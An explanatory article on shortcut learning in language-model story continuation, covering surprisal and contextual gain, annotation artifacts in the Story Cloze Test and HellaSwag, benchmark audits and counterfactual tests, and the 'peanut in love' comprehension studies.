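# Shortcuts in Story Continuation: When Language Models Follow Surface Statistics Instead of the Plot

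## How a language model continues a story, and what a shortcut is

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a story, it computes how likely each possible next word is. Software picks one of those words, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Writers use such programs to draft fiction. Researchers test them by having them continue a story freely or choose between endings written by a person.

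A language model can continue a story correctly for different reasons. It may use what the story has established, such as who is in the room, who has a broken leg, or who does not eat meat. It may also use cues that usually accompany good continuations, such as what people generally do in restaurants, how a well-known plot goes, or how polished prose sounds. Machine-learning researchers call a rule that relies on such cues a shortcut. In most stories, the cues and the plot lead to the same sentence, so a good sentence is weak evidence of which the model used. A story can reveal a shortcut if it is written so that the cue and the plot support different continuations.

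### Predicting the next token

The units are tokens: words, or pieces of words. Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, give the usual formal definition, on which a language model is a probability distribution over all strings of tokens. Any such distribution factors from left to right:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

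(One more factor gives the probability that the text stops at that point.) The formula allows each word's probability to depend on any earlier part of the text, up to the length that the model can take in. For example, the probability of the word after "Mary ordered" can depend on a remark about her diet on page one. How strongly it depends on that remark has to be measured, and much of the research on story shortcuts tries to do this.

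The probabilities come from pretraining, which *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes as a loop. Engineers start by setting the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, to random values. The model then predicts each token in a passage of real text from the tokens before it. A loss function scores the predictions, and an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts the weights to make the passage more probable. This process repeats for each passage in a very large collection of text.

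The loss rests on surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came:

$$s(x_t)=-\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A token with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability one in a thousand has about 10. High surprisal means that the token was unexpected. The training loss is the average surprisal per token, and perplexity is the exponential of that average:

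$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation using the sentence "I really like chocolate". It takes the probability the model gives "chocolate" after "I really like", does the same for each of the other target tokens, and averages the negative logs. In an invented example, "really", "like" and "chocolate" get probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. The average surprisal is then 2.30 in natural logarithms and the perplexity is 10, equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

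Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress for AI developers, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the resulting figures for 13 OpenAI models. Those figures come from held-out computer code, so they bear on fiction only indirectly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores also depend on the training data and on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, which makes model families hard to compare. In a story, a contradicted detail affects only a handful of tokens among thousands, so a model could have an excellent average over many novels and still get such details wrong. Researchers who study coherence therefore tend to look at the perplexity of one chosen sentence, given everything before it, within a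 single model.

All of this describes a base model, which has only been pretrained. The assistants most people use have also been post-trained on instructions, human preferences or rewards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to write code, solve science problems and act as a helpful assistant. A base model's probabilities approximate how often text like its training data continues in a given way. Hopton and colleagues note that post-training shifts these probabilities away from raw corpus frequency. When a base model continues a story with something commonplace, frequency in the training text is therefore a plausible cause. If an assistant does the same, habits that post-training rewarded may also have contributed.

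### Coherence and the situation model

*A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) defines a story as anything told as a causally linked set of events involving some shared characters. This definition is deliberately broad and requires no drama or obstacle to overcome, but it excludes a list of unrelated sentences, even if each one is true and well written.

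According to psychologists who study reading, a reader builds a situation model, a running representation of who is in the story, what they are like, where they are and what has happened. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) describes this model as a network of semantic and causal relations that joins the text to the reader's prior knowledge. A story is coherent when all its events, characters and rules can fit into one consistent interpretation.

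A sentence is locally coherent if it fits the sentences just before it, which the reader still holds in short-term memory. It is globally coherent if it also fits relevant information from further back. In one of a set of paired stories for testing readers, Mary is a vegetarian who later orders a cheeseburger. If the lines just before the order describe a long drive, an empty stomach and a menu, the order is locally coherent. It clashes only with what the story said about Mary earlier.

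According to de Langis and colleagues, the psychologists Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien found in 1993 that human readers detect a global inconsistency at once, even when the neighbouring sentences fit together. An explanation in the text, such as Mary having given up her diet, reduces the effect but does not remove it. So readers check each sentence against the whole situation, not only against its neighbours.

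A story event can be surprising without being incoherent. Many good stories depend on an event that no reader would have predicted but that fits everything before it. De Langis and colleagues warn that researchers who measure a model's internal activity may mistake a response to unexpectedness for a response to incoherence. Surprisal has the same weakness, since it is a single number that doesn't separate the two.

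### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a number of known machine learning failures as shortcut learning. By their definition, a shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but stops working when the test conditions get harder. Their simplest example is a small neural network that they trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned to use their position rather than their shape.

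Several rules would have passed the easy test, including going by shape or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing on pictures with the familiar arrangement could not distinguish these rules. That requires out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differ systematically from the training data, and the difference has to break the link between the cue and the right answer.

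In story continuation, a shortcut is a rule that gets familiar stories right by using a cue other than the one the task is meant to test, and that fails when the two cues lead to different answers. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on who is judging, and nothing in the star pictures showed that the network was supposed to use shape. In a test with two endings, the designer decides which one is correct. Free continuation is less clear-cut, because most stories allow hundreds of acceptable next sentences, and a commonplace one is a mistake only if earlier events in the story rule it out.

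They also propose that a network should not be credited with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains the result, a rule of caution adapted from one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan formulated for animal behaviour. This is a sensible burden of proof, but it doesn't show that the network lacks the ability, and they add that neural networks do have the potential to acquire such abilities. If a shortcut could explain a model's score, a separate test is needed to find out whether the model uses it.

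### Prior plausibility and contextual gain

A short piece of algebra makes the contrast between cue and plot easier to measure. For any story and any ending with a probability above zero,

$$\log P(\text{ending}\mid\text{story})=\log P(\text{ending})+\log\frac{P(\text{ending}\mid\text{story})}{P(\text{ending})}$$

The first term on the right is the prior plausibility, which is how probable the ending is when the model has not seen the story. The second is the contextual gain, which is how much the story raises or lowers that log-probability. The equation is an identity, so it holds regardless of how the model works inside. Statisticians call the gain pointwise mutual information, and it equals the surprisal of the ending without the story minus its surprisal with the story.

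In an example with invented numbers, a model continues a story about Mary, a vegetarian who is ordering dinner. Without the story, the model gives "ordered a cheeseburger" a probability of 0.020 and "ordered the lentil soup" a probability of 0.001. With the story, the cheeseburger becomes five times less likely, at 0.004, and the soup becomes three times more likely, at 0.003.

| Continuation | Prior | Effect of the story | Probability after the story | As natural logarithms |
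|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordered a cheeseburger | 0.020 | ÷ 5 | 0.004 | −3.91 − 1.61 = −5.52 |
| ordered the lentil soup | 0.001 | × 3 | 0.003 | −6.91 + 1.10 = −5.81 |

The cheeseburger is still the likelier continuation, although the story moved both probabilities in the right direction. The odds favoring the cheeseburger started at 20 to 1, and the story cut them by a factor of 15, to 4 to 3. Software that always picks the likelier of these two continuations would pick the cheeseburger every time, and software that samples between them in proportion to their probabilities would pick it in four cases out of seven on average. Someone who saw only the output might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored Mary's diet, when it had given the diet too little weight.

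Any sound prediction starts from a prior based on what is common and adjusts it for the evidence, so the cheeseburger is a reasonable bet in a story that mentions nobody's diet. The model takes a shortcut when the gain is too small for what the story has established. Comparing the same ending after two different stories isolates that gain, because log P(ending) appears on both sides and cancels, whereas comparing two endings after one story leaves both priors in the result.

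Real probabilities behave in a similar way. Hopton and colleagues used the language model mGPT to compute the surprisal of two words after "The soup was seasoned with". The context raised the log-probability of "coriander" by 22.94 and that of "salt" by only 16.67, but "salt" was still much more likely, with a surprisal of 2.96 against 8.58 for "coriander". "Salt" is a good continuation here, so a larger gain does not automatically make a word the better choice. The gains also depend heavily on how the prior is estimated. When they took word frequencies from a standard frequency list instead of from mGPT, the two gains were almost equal, at 11.52 and 11.66.

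The prior is even harder to determine for a whole ending. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, compute the probability of an ending as the product of its token probabilities, so each additional token lowers it. The probability also depends on wording. In one of their examples, a question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but the model assigns most of its probability to "bathtub", a more common name for much the same answer. A low prior may therefore mean that an event is rare, or only that the phrase is rare or long. They also found that estimates of an answer's probability vary wildly when no text precedes it, so they measured it after a short neutral stub such as "because".

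They tried the decomposition on the Story Cloze Test, in which a system picks the right ending for a four-sentence story from two candidates. The largest GPT-3 model, from 2020, scored 51.9% when it ranked endings by prior alone, which is close to chance. It scored 79.3% when it ranked them by probability given the story, and 84.0% when it ranked them by contextual gain. So in some items the story favoured the right ending but the prior outweighed it, as with Mary. But a simple correction for length reached 83.1%, so much of the prior's effect probably came from the length of the endings, and little from how common the events are. On HellaSwag, another test of choosing continuations, removing the prior lowered the score from 57.6% to 53.5%.

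### Keeping to the plot, being typical, and seeming novel

Suppose the story has established that Mary is a vegetarian and has brought her to a diner. "She ordered the lentil soup" keeps to the plot because it fits the situation model and the story has made it more likely. "She ordered a cheeseburger" is typical of the world, since many people order one in diners. A continuation can also be typical of other texts. If a stranger sits down opposite Mary and turns out to be her lost brother, the twist is plausible because similar twists happen in other stories.

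"She ordered the sound of rain, and the waiter wrote it down" seems novel. Few diners have heard such an order, nothing earlier in the story prepares for it, and an editor could cut it without affecting the rest. Its prior is low and its contextual gain is near zero. But novelty for a reader can differ from rarity for a model. The sentence may strike a reader as fresh and still be a stock move in some literary prose. If so, a model trained on much of that prose will predict it fairly easily.

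More than one of these descriptions can fit the same sentence, and which ones fit depends on the story. If Mary renounces vegetarianism in the car park, ordering the cheeseburger both follows the plot and remains typical. If she enters a café that an earlier chapter described as selling weather by the cup, ordering the sound of rain makes sense. To tell which description applies, we have to change the story and see whether the continuation changes with it, because neither the sentence's surprisal nor its literary polish is enough to identify it.

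### What training on prediction rewards

The training loss has no term for coherence. It falls whenever the model gets better at predicting real text on average, whatever cues it uses. Even before modern language models, researchers found that a system could do well on a story test while ignoring the story. Mostafazadeh and colleagues describe an older exercise, the narrative cloze test, in which a system sees a chain of events with one missing and ranks guesses for the gap. Ranking the guesses by how often each event appears in the corpus, which in practice means always proposing "X said", was an extremely strong baseline.

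The reward for using the story has an exact size. Let S be a story and E its continuation, both drawn from the training text, and let P be their true distribution. The best predictor that ignores S has an average surprisal of H(E), the entropy of the continuations. The best predictor that uses S has an average surprisal of H(E | S). The difference is

$$H(E)-H(E\mid S)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E)}\right]\ge 0$$

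which is the contextual gain averaged over the whole training text. It is never negative, so in the long run prediction always pays a model for using the story, or at worst pays nothing. But it pays by the average. Imagine that one restaurant scene in a hundred contains a fact about somebody's diet, and that using the fact saves 3 bits when the order comes. Spread over all restaurant scenes, the saving is 0.03 bits. Learning what people generally order saves something in nearly every scene. Both lessons lower the loss, and the general one lowers it sooner and by far more.

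Training also seems likely to settle on the easy cue. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that the standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, favours simple functions, and that the usual loss for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. They add that larger datasets rarely remove the opportunity for shortcuts, since many rely on real regularities. Their evidence comes mostly from classifiers, though, and the effect probably differs in degree for next-token prediction. A classifier can reach a loss near zero on its training pictures using location alone, but prose never becomes fully predictable, so a language model that has learned the common patterns can still lower its surprisal by modelling the story better.

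In fiction, an author may mention that Mary is a vegetarian because she is going to eat a cheeseburger, as a joke or as a lapse that matters later. So the most probable continuation in the training text can differ from the most coherent one for reasons unrelated to a model's weaknesses.

Training a model to predict can produce something like tracking. De Langis and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a version of GPT only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers never gave it the state of the board, but they could recover that state from its internal activations. The legality of an Othello move depends on the whole position, so a model that relied on a cue such as "moves that are common at this stage" would make many errors that a representation of the board could remove. Evidence from language was more mixed. Also in 2023,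 Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster tested whether models could keep track of the changing states of things in a text, and only the models trained on both prose and computer code did so robustly. One plausible reason is that predicting code requires tracking much more often than predicting fiction does. Every other line of a program may depend on a value set forty lines earlier, whereas a character's diet may matter once in a novel.

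## Picking the right ending without reading the story

Mostafazadeh and colleagues built the Story Cloze Test to replace the narrative cloze test, on which a program could do well by always proposing "X said". They paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write about 50,000 everyday five-sentence stories. Other workers read the first four sentences of 13,500 stories and wrote a right and a wrong ending for each. Both endings had to involve a character from the story and be realistic and sensible when read alone. Three more workers judged each story with both endings. The researchers kept a case only if all three found the right ending coherent with the story and none found the wrong one coherent, which left 3,742 cases. In one case, Karen's college roommate invites her to a concert, Karen happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. The right ending is "Karen became good friends with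 her roommate" and the wrong one is "Karen hated her roommate".

These precautions seemed to work. Programs that matched the ending to the story by shared words or by mood scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Choosing the ending whose main event got more search-engine hits scored 52.0%. The best program, a neural network trained to match stories with their endings, scored 58.5%, while people scored 100%. Mostafazadeh and colleagues thought it safe to say that any model that did well on the test would show "some level of deeper story understanding". But the search-engine method was the only test of whether the content of the endings could give the answer away without the story, and it covered just one cue, how common the main event is.

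### A classifier that received only the endings

A year later, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, tested a classifier that never received the story. It used logistic regression, which adds up weighted scores from many small cues and turns the total into a probability. The cues were the length of the ending, runs of four characters, and runs of one to five words in which grammatical labels replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It learned the weights from 3,366 labelled endings in the half of the data set aside for development. Judging one ending at a time, it was right in 64.5% of cases. When it picked the likelier ending of each pair, its accuracy rose to 72.4%, 2.3 percentage points below the best system of the time, which used the story.

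Each cue was weak on its own. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. Wrong endings more often started with a name, finished with a common noun and used negative words such as "hates". Right endings had more pronouns and adjectives, used "and" more, and more often finished with a past-tense verb. In Karen's story, both endings start with her name and finish with "roommate", so "hated" is the only obvious cue.

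The same person wrote both endings of each pair, so differences between authors cannot explain the pattern. Schwartz and colleagues attribute it to the writing task. Workers continued the story for the right ending, but for the wrong one they had to write a sentence that made sense alone and didn't fit the story. Deceptive writing also tends to have fewer pronouns and more negative words than truthful writing, and the researchers hypothesize that the two tasks put writers in different states of mind.

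Their other comparisons support this explanation. The classifier could also tell the endings people had written for their own stories from the right endings that strangers supplied later, with 68.5% accuracy, although both kinds are coherent. On COPA, an older test of everyday cause and effect, it scored 53.2%, close to chance. COPA's writers were told to be brief and avoid names, but the dataset is also much smaller, which may explain part of the difference.

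This cue is different from prior plausibility, which left GPT-3 close to chance on the same test. The wrong endings were about as probable as the right ones, as the instructions to the workers intended. The writers' habits help only a program trained on labelled examples of both kinds of ending. Without that training, a language model has no obvious basis for treating an opening name as a sign of a wrong ending. Many of the systems competing on the test had that training, because their builders used the development half in place of the official training stories, which included no wrong endings.

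The story did contain information that style lacked. Schwartz and colleagues also trained a small language model on the complete stories. It scored 55% when it ranked endings by their probability given the story, and 67.7% by contextual gain. Adding its probabilities to the style cues raised the classifier's score by only 2.8 points, from 72.4% to 75.2%, which was a new record.

### One sentence of the story, and a rebuilt test

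Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test*, varied how much of the story a neural network received. They turned each sentence into a list of 4,800 numbers, using an encoder that other researchers had trained on a large collection of books. The network scored 72.6% with the ending alone, 76.5% with the ending and the story's fourth sentence, and 71.6% with the ending and all four sentences. The best version could therefore check only whether an ending fit the sentence just before it, and could not detect a contradiction with anything earlier in the story.

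The experiment is too weak to show that the first three sentences were useless. Srinivasan and colleagues propose that a default guess from the fourth sentence is often correct and that more context can conflict with it, or that the workers wrote their endings mainly with that sentence in mind. The full-story version may also have done worse because it needed an extra component to combine the four sentences and had to learn how from fewer than 2,000 stories. The researchers also trained it only once, whereas they averaged the other versions' results over five runs. The evidence is stronger for the gain of almost four points from the fourth sentence than for the loss from adding the other three.

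They also report an experiment by Zheng Cai, Lifu Tu and Kevin Gimpel in which a human judge chose the right endings with 78% accuracy without seeing the story. People could therefore exploit the flaw as well as classifiers could.

Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) set out to repair the test in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*. They first built their own ending-only baseline, a classifier that chooses between endings without the story, and it scored 71.5%. Length, mood and sentence complexity together gave only 50.3%, even though right endings were measurably longer and more cheerful. Most of the signal came from short runs of words, which gave 69.7% alone. The word "pizza", for example, was common in wrong endings, perhaps because workers who needed a wrong object in a hurry thought of a common one.

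The new version started with 5,000 new stories and kept each author's own last sentence as the right ending. A second worker created the wrong ending by altering that sentence until the story no longer made sense. The altered sentence had to make sense on its own and could differ in length by at most three words, and the worker could not just insert "not". This left much less room for the second worker's personal habits. After further checks by other workers, the new development and test sets had 1,571 stories each.

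On the new test, the ending-only classifier fell from 71.5% to 64.4%, while people still scored 100%. The leading system, which combined the sequence of events, changes in mood and consistency of topic, fell from 77.6% to 60.8%. Although it was designed to follow the story, it now did worse than the classifier that saw only the endings. Sharma and colleagues conclude that it had picked up the old biases through the endings in its event sequences. They are probably right, though lightly edited endings may also be harder to tell apart for a system that uses the story. The researchers also concede that 64.4% is high for a program with no access to the plot, and that the new endings must contain patterns they had not found.

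### Machine-written endings: SWAG and HellaSwag

If people leave traces when they write wrong endings, a machine could write them instead. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, did this for 113,000 questions built from video captions. Each question gives a caption and the start of the next one, such as a woman taking a seat at a piano, and offers four ways to go on. The right one is what the real next caption described. They chose the wrong ones by a procedure they named adversarial filtering:

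1. A language model writes a large pool of endings for each context (1,023 in SWAG), and a few of them become provisional wrong answers.
2. The program splits the questions at random into two parts and trains a classifier on one part to distinguish real endings from generated ones.
3. In the other part, it replaces generated endings that the classifier caught easily with endings from the pool that are harder for it to catch.
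4. It makes a new random split and repeats the process until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

Finally, human workers remove generated endings that fit the context too well to count as wrong.

SWAG's filter used classifiers that relied only on stylistic features such as length, common words and perplexity. During filtering, their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. A stronger network given only the endings still scored 43.6%, compared with 25% for guessing, and Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained. The best system with the full context reached 59.2%, compared with 88% for people. Within months BERT, a language model from Google, passed 86%.

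In the follow-up paper, *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how BERT had done it. They trained and tested it on altered versions of SWAG. BERT scored 86.7% with the context, 74.8% with only the endings, and 60.4% with only the endings and their words in random order. Shuffling the words destroys the story, so BERT must have learned which words the generator tended to use. The generator was the weak point. When they reran the filter with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy on the old generator's endings stayed at about 75% or higher, however many endings the program swapped. With endings by OpenAI's first GPT model, it fell below 30%.

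HellaSwag used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It added how-to articles from WikiHow to the video captions. The WikiHow endings were two sentences long, which was long enough for GPT to make mistakes that people noticed and BERT did not. One wrong WikiHow ending advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. People scored 95.6% on the finished test of 70,000 questions, and BERT scored 47.3%. A version of BERT trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, which suggests that its success on SWAG relied little on general knowledge of what happens next.

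The filter's protection was temporary because it removed only the cues that BERT could find in text written by a 2018 model. Zellers and colleagues foresaw that a later model might succeed through spurious patterns, and recommended that when this happened, researchers build a new dataset designed to defeat that model. Developers instead kept using HellaSwag for years. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open models on three tests, giving them only the answer options and a few worked examples to show the format. The largest model, Meta's LLaMA-2 70B, scored 58.5% on HellaSwag without any context, well above BERT's score with it. HellaSwag was the only one of the three tests to pair human-written right answers with machine-written wrong ones.

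### What the audit of HellaSwag found

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label faults in all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set. The model flagged grammatical errors or typos in 24.1% of the right answers and in 68.6% of the sets of wrong ones. In 85.1% of questions, it labelled at least one wrong option as implausible whatever the context. One such option is an instruction to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

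The true share could be a good deal lower than 85.1%, because people evidently differ on what counts as implausible in itself. Two people labelled a sample of 100 questions and agreed on this criterion only 40% of the time. Gemini's labels matched one person's on 79% of the questions and the other's on 47%. The two people agreed much more often about grammar in the wrong options, at 73%.

Length affects the scores too. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, was right in 72% of questions where the right answer was the longest option and in 59% of the others. The usual scoring method takes the average log-probability per token. Tokens late in a passage have more text before them and are easier to predict, so a long option tends to get a better average whatever it is about. Always choosing the longest option would do no better than guessing, since it is the right answer in only about 23%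 of questions. The preference for length is therefore a source of error, though it helps when the right answer happens to be the longest.

In the central experiment, Chizhov and colleagues removed the context and tested ten models, eight with 1 to 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and two with 32 billion. On average, about 68% of predictions stayed the same, and the share was similar when "Lorem ipsum" filler replaced the context. All ten models answered the same 18% of questions correctly without the context. Many of the unchanged predictions were wrong, so the models had not simply memorised the answers.

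A program needs labelled examples to learn that wrong endings in the original Story Cloze Test tend to open with a name, but a language model can exploit HellaSwag's flaw without them because it already assigns garbled text a low probability. On HellaSwag, an ending's plausibility without its context therefore points towards the right answer. This may be why, when Holtzman and colleagues removed this prior, GPT-3's score rose on the Story Cloze Test but fell on HellaSwag.

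### Being able to ignore the story, and ignoring it

Chizhov and colleagues conclude from these results that the question text is not decisive in about 68% of cases, and that HellaSwag cannot adequately measure commonsense reasoning. This is well supported as a criticism of the test, but the audit's own figures show that it is much weaker as a description of how the models answer when they have the context.

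The table gives percentages of questions for five of the researchers' twelve runs. In some runs, a model saw all four options and chose one by number. In others, the researchers ranked the options by average log-probability. The last column, calculated from the others, covers the questions a model missed without the context and shows how many of them it got right with the context.

| Model and method | Right both ways | Right only with context | Right only without | Same wrong answer | Different wrong answers | Misses corrected by context |
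|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, choosing | 67 | 25 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, ranking | 60 | 24 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 62% |
| OLMo 2 32B, choosing | 45 | 41 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ranking | 43 | 19 | 4 | 26 | 7 | 37% |
| Pythia 1B, ranking | 32 | 14 | 5 | 39 | 10 | 22% |

Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the same answer with and without the context on 70% of questions when it chose by number. Nearly all of those answers were right, and a model that uses the context would also keep its right answers. Suppose a perfect reader could guess 70% of the answers from the options alone. With the context, this reader would keep those answers and correct all the others, so exactly 70% would stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the agreement figure whether a model reads perfectly or ignores the context on most questions.

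The questions that Qwen missed without the context are more informative, because it could not have corrected those answers by looking at the options alone. It missed 30% of all questions without the context, and with the context it corrected 25 of those 30 percentage points. Pythia 1B, a small model from the research group EleutherAI, missed 63% without the context and corrected only 14 points of that with it. On 39% of questions it gave the same wrong answer both times. The context had little effect there, either because the model gave it too little weight or because it could not work out what followed.

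When Qwen answered a question correctly both with and without the context, we can't tell what it used when the context was present. Removing the context also makes the input strange, which can cause errors unrelated to the missing information. Without the context, OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 65% when the researchers ranked its probabilities but 50% when it had to choose a number, so some of its 41-point drop may reflect confusion about the task.

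A test is flawed if some rule can pick the right endings more often than chance without the story. An ending-only baseline can reveal this flaw in the questions, but it cannot show that a model ignores the story when it has it. For example, a human judge picked the right Story Cloze endings 78% of the time without the stories, while people who read the stories score 100%. The 78% doesn't show that those readers ignore the stories.

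Models can also pick the right ending without the story and without relying on a surface cue. Balepur and colleagues had models guess the missing question from the options and then answer their own question. On HellaSwag, three of the four models did better this way than when they picked from the options directly. On a set of science exam questions, the researchers examined 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 had guessed an answerable question and then chosen the right answer. The guessed question meant the same as the original in 42% of them. In *BenchMarker*, which presents a toolkit for finding faulty test questions, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found that models did much better on questions they could also answer from the options alone, but slightly worse on questions the toolkit flagged as containing shortcuts.

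To find out what a model does with the context, researchers have to change the context and keep the options the same. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It took examples that a classifier could label from the second sentence alone and edited the first sentence so that the right label changed. Models trained on both sentences often predicted the new label despite a strong cue in the unchanged second sentence, so they had learned to use the context even though their training data was full of such cues. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to more tasks and datasets and got more mixed results. Depending on the task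 and the data, some models that received the full input still relied on cues in one part of it.

In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested 12 larger language models on 820 questions collected in pairs. Both questions in a pair had the same two options but different right answers, so a rule that looked only at the options could do no better than chance. A model that owed its rank on the original questions to such a rule should have ranked lower on the paired ones. None did, and the two rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means identical order. They conclude that none of the models was a "choices-only cheater". But if all 12 had relied on the options to a similar degree, they would all have lost points and the order would have stayed the same. The questions also came from six other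 commonsense tests, not from HellaSwag.

### Rewritten questions: HellaSwag-Pro

In *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the HellaSwag questions. They had a language model rewrite each of 1,600 English and Chinese questions in seven ways, and people checked the resulting 11,200 variants. Four of the seven types reword the question, ask for the reason behind the events, ask for the sentences in the right order, or give the ending and ask which context led to it. The other three change which ending is right by negating the question, altering the context so that a formerly wrong option becomes right, or altering it so that no option fits and "none of the above" is the answer.

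All 41 models did worse on the variants. The most robust, OpenAI's GPT-4o, fell from 90.0% on the originals to 76.1%, while people scored 96.0% on the originals and 96.9% on the variants. Rewording had little effect. For almost all models, more than half of the loss came from negation and from altered contexts that made another option right. In both cases, the ending that used to be correct is still on the list.

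Negated questions were by far the hardest, with an average accuracy of 9.01%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the models must have favoured particular wrong answers. In one example, a woman walks up to a barbell and grasps it, and the model has to pick what she will not do. Three of the options describe her lifting the weight or getting ready to, which is what people with barbells usually do. A model that ranks options by how well they suit the scene will choose one of these, as if the word "not" were missing.

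But the option marked correct in this example is "swings and lands in her arms", one of the garbled endings from the original HellaSwag, which a reader can reach only by elimination. The same phrase is the correct answer to a version in which the woman changes her mind about lifting, where it makes hardly any sense. Some of the drop may therefore come from models rejecting badly written endings, though people handled them well enough.

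Scores on the rewritten questions depended on how the models were asked as well as on the models themselves. For the open models, Li and colleagues first ranked the options by log-probability, which gives prior plausibility its full weight, and the average score was 44.8%. The average rose to 65.5% when the models saw three worked examples with reasoning in English and then reasoned in English themselves before answering. Asking for reasoning without the worked examples gave 37.6%, lower than ranking by log-probability. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

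## When a story should overturn ordinary expectations

In 2022, an employee of a company that used language models to write fiction described a short story that stated several times that a character named Sally was a man. When the narrator spilled some milk and told Sally, GPT-3 continued with "she said", giving "she" a probability of 100%. The employee thought such models sometimes give more weight to what is typical in the world, where most people called Sally are women, than to the story.

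This is one sentence from a 2020 model, so it is little evidence of how often the problem occurs. Psychologists had already written stories that allow a more systematic test. In these stories the ordinary expectation is wrong, and a reader has to give it up to follow the plot.

### The peanut in love

In *When Peanuts Fall in Love* (2006), Nieuwland and Van Berkum used electrodes to record the brain activity of Dutch students listening to such stories. In one story, a woman sees a smiling peanut that dances and sings about a girl he has just met. The fifth sentence describes the peanut as either "in love" or "salted". Outside the story, "salted" is the natural description, because lifeless things can't be in love.

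The researchers measured the N400, a negative swing in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins and is larger when the word is harder to relate to its context. Across 60 stories and 42 listeners, "salted" produced a larger N400 than "in love", so the story had made the impossible description easier to process than the ordinary one. If listeners had first worked out what the sentence meant by itself and consulted the story afterwards, "in love" should have produced the larger N400.

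An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that this takes a few sentences. Listeners heard a story in which a psychotherapist receives a visit from either a troubled sailor or a troubled yacht. In the opening sentence, "yacht" produced a larger N400 than "sailor", but by the third sentence the difference had disappeared. In that third sentence, the verb just before the noun, "consoled", still produced a slightly larger N400 in the yacht version, but by the fifth sentence the verb showed no difference either. Nieuwland and Van Berkum infer that listeners were already anticipating the yacht in the third sentence but had not quite accepted it as something one could console. Almost all the listeners later said they had pictured the objects as cartoon characters.

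Listeners might also have reacted less to "yacht" because they had heard it several times. The peanut experiment avoids this problem because neither "salted" nor "in love" appears earlier in the story.

### Shrinking a preference and reversing it

Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023), in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, gave the 60 Dutch stories to six Dutch language models. They compared the surprisal of the two descriptions after the whole story and after only the start of the final sentence ("The peanut was"). They call it a reduction effect if the story shrinks the preference for "salted", and a reversal effect if "in love" becomes more expected than "salted".

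The split between prior plausibility and contextual gain makes the difference exact. A reduction only requires the story to raise the log-probability of "in love" by more than that of "salted". For a reversal, the extra gain must also exceed the head start that "salted" had:

$$\text{gain}(\text{in love})-\text{gain}(\text{salted})>\log P(\text{salted})-\log P(\text{in love})$$

Here P is the probability when the model sees only the start of the final sentence. The vegetarian's dinner order in the first section was a reduction without a reversal, because the story made the soup more likely relative to the cheeseburger, but the cheeseburger remained slightly more likely.

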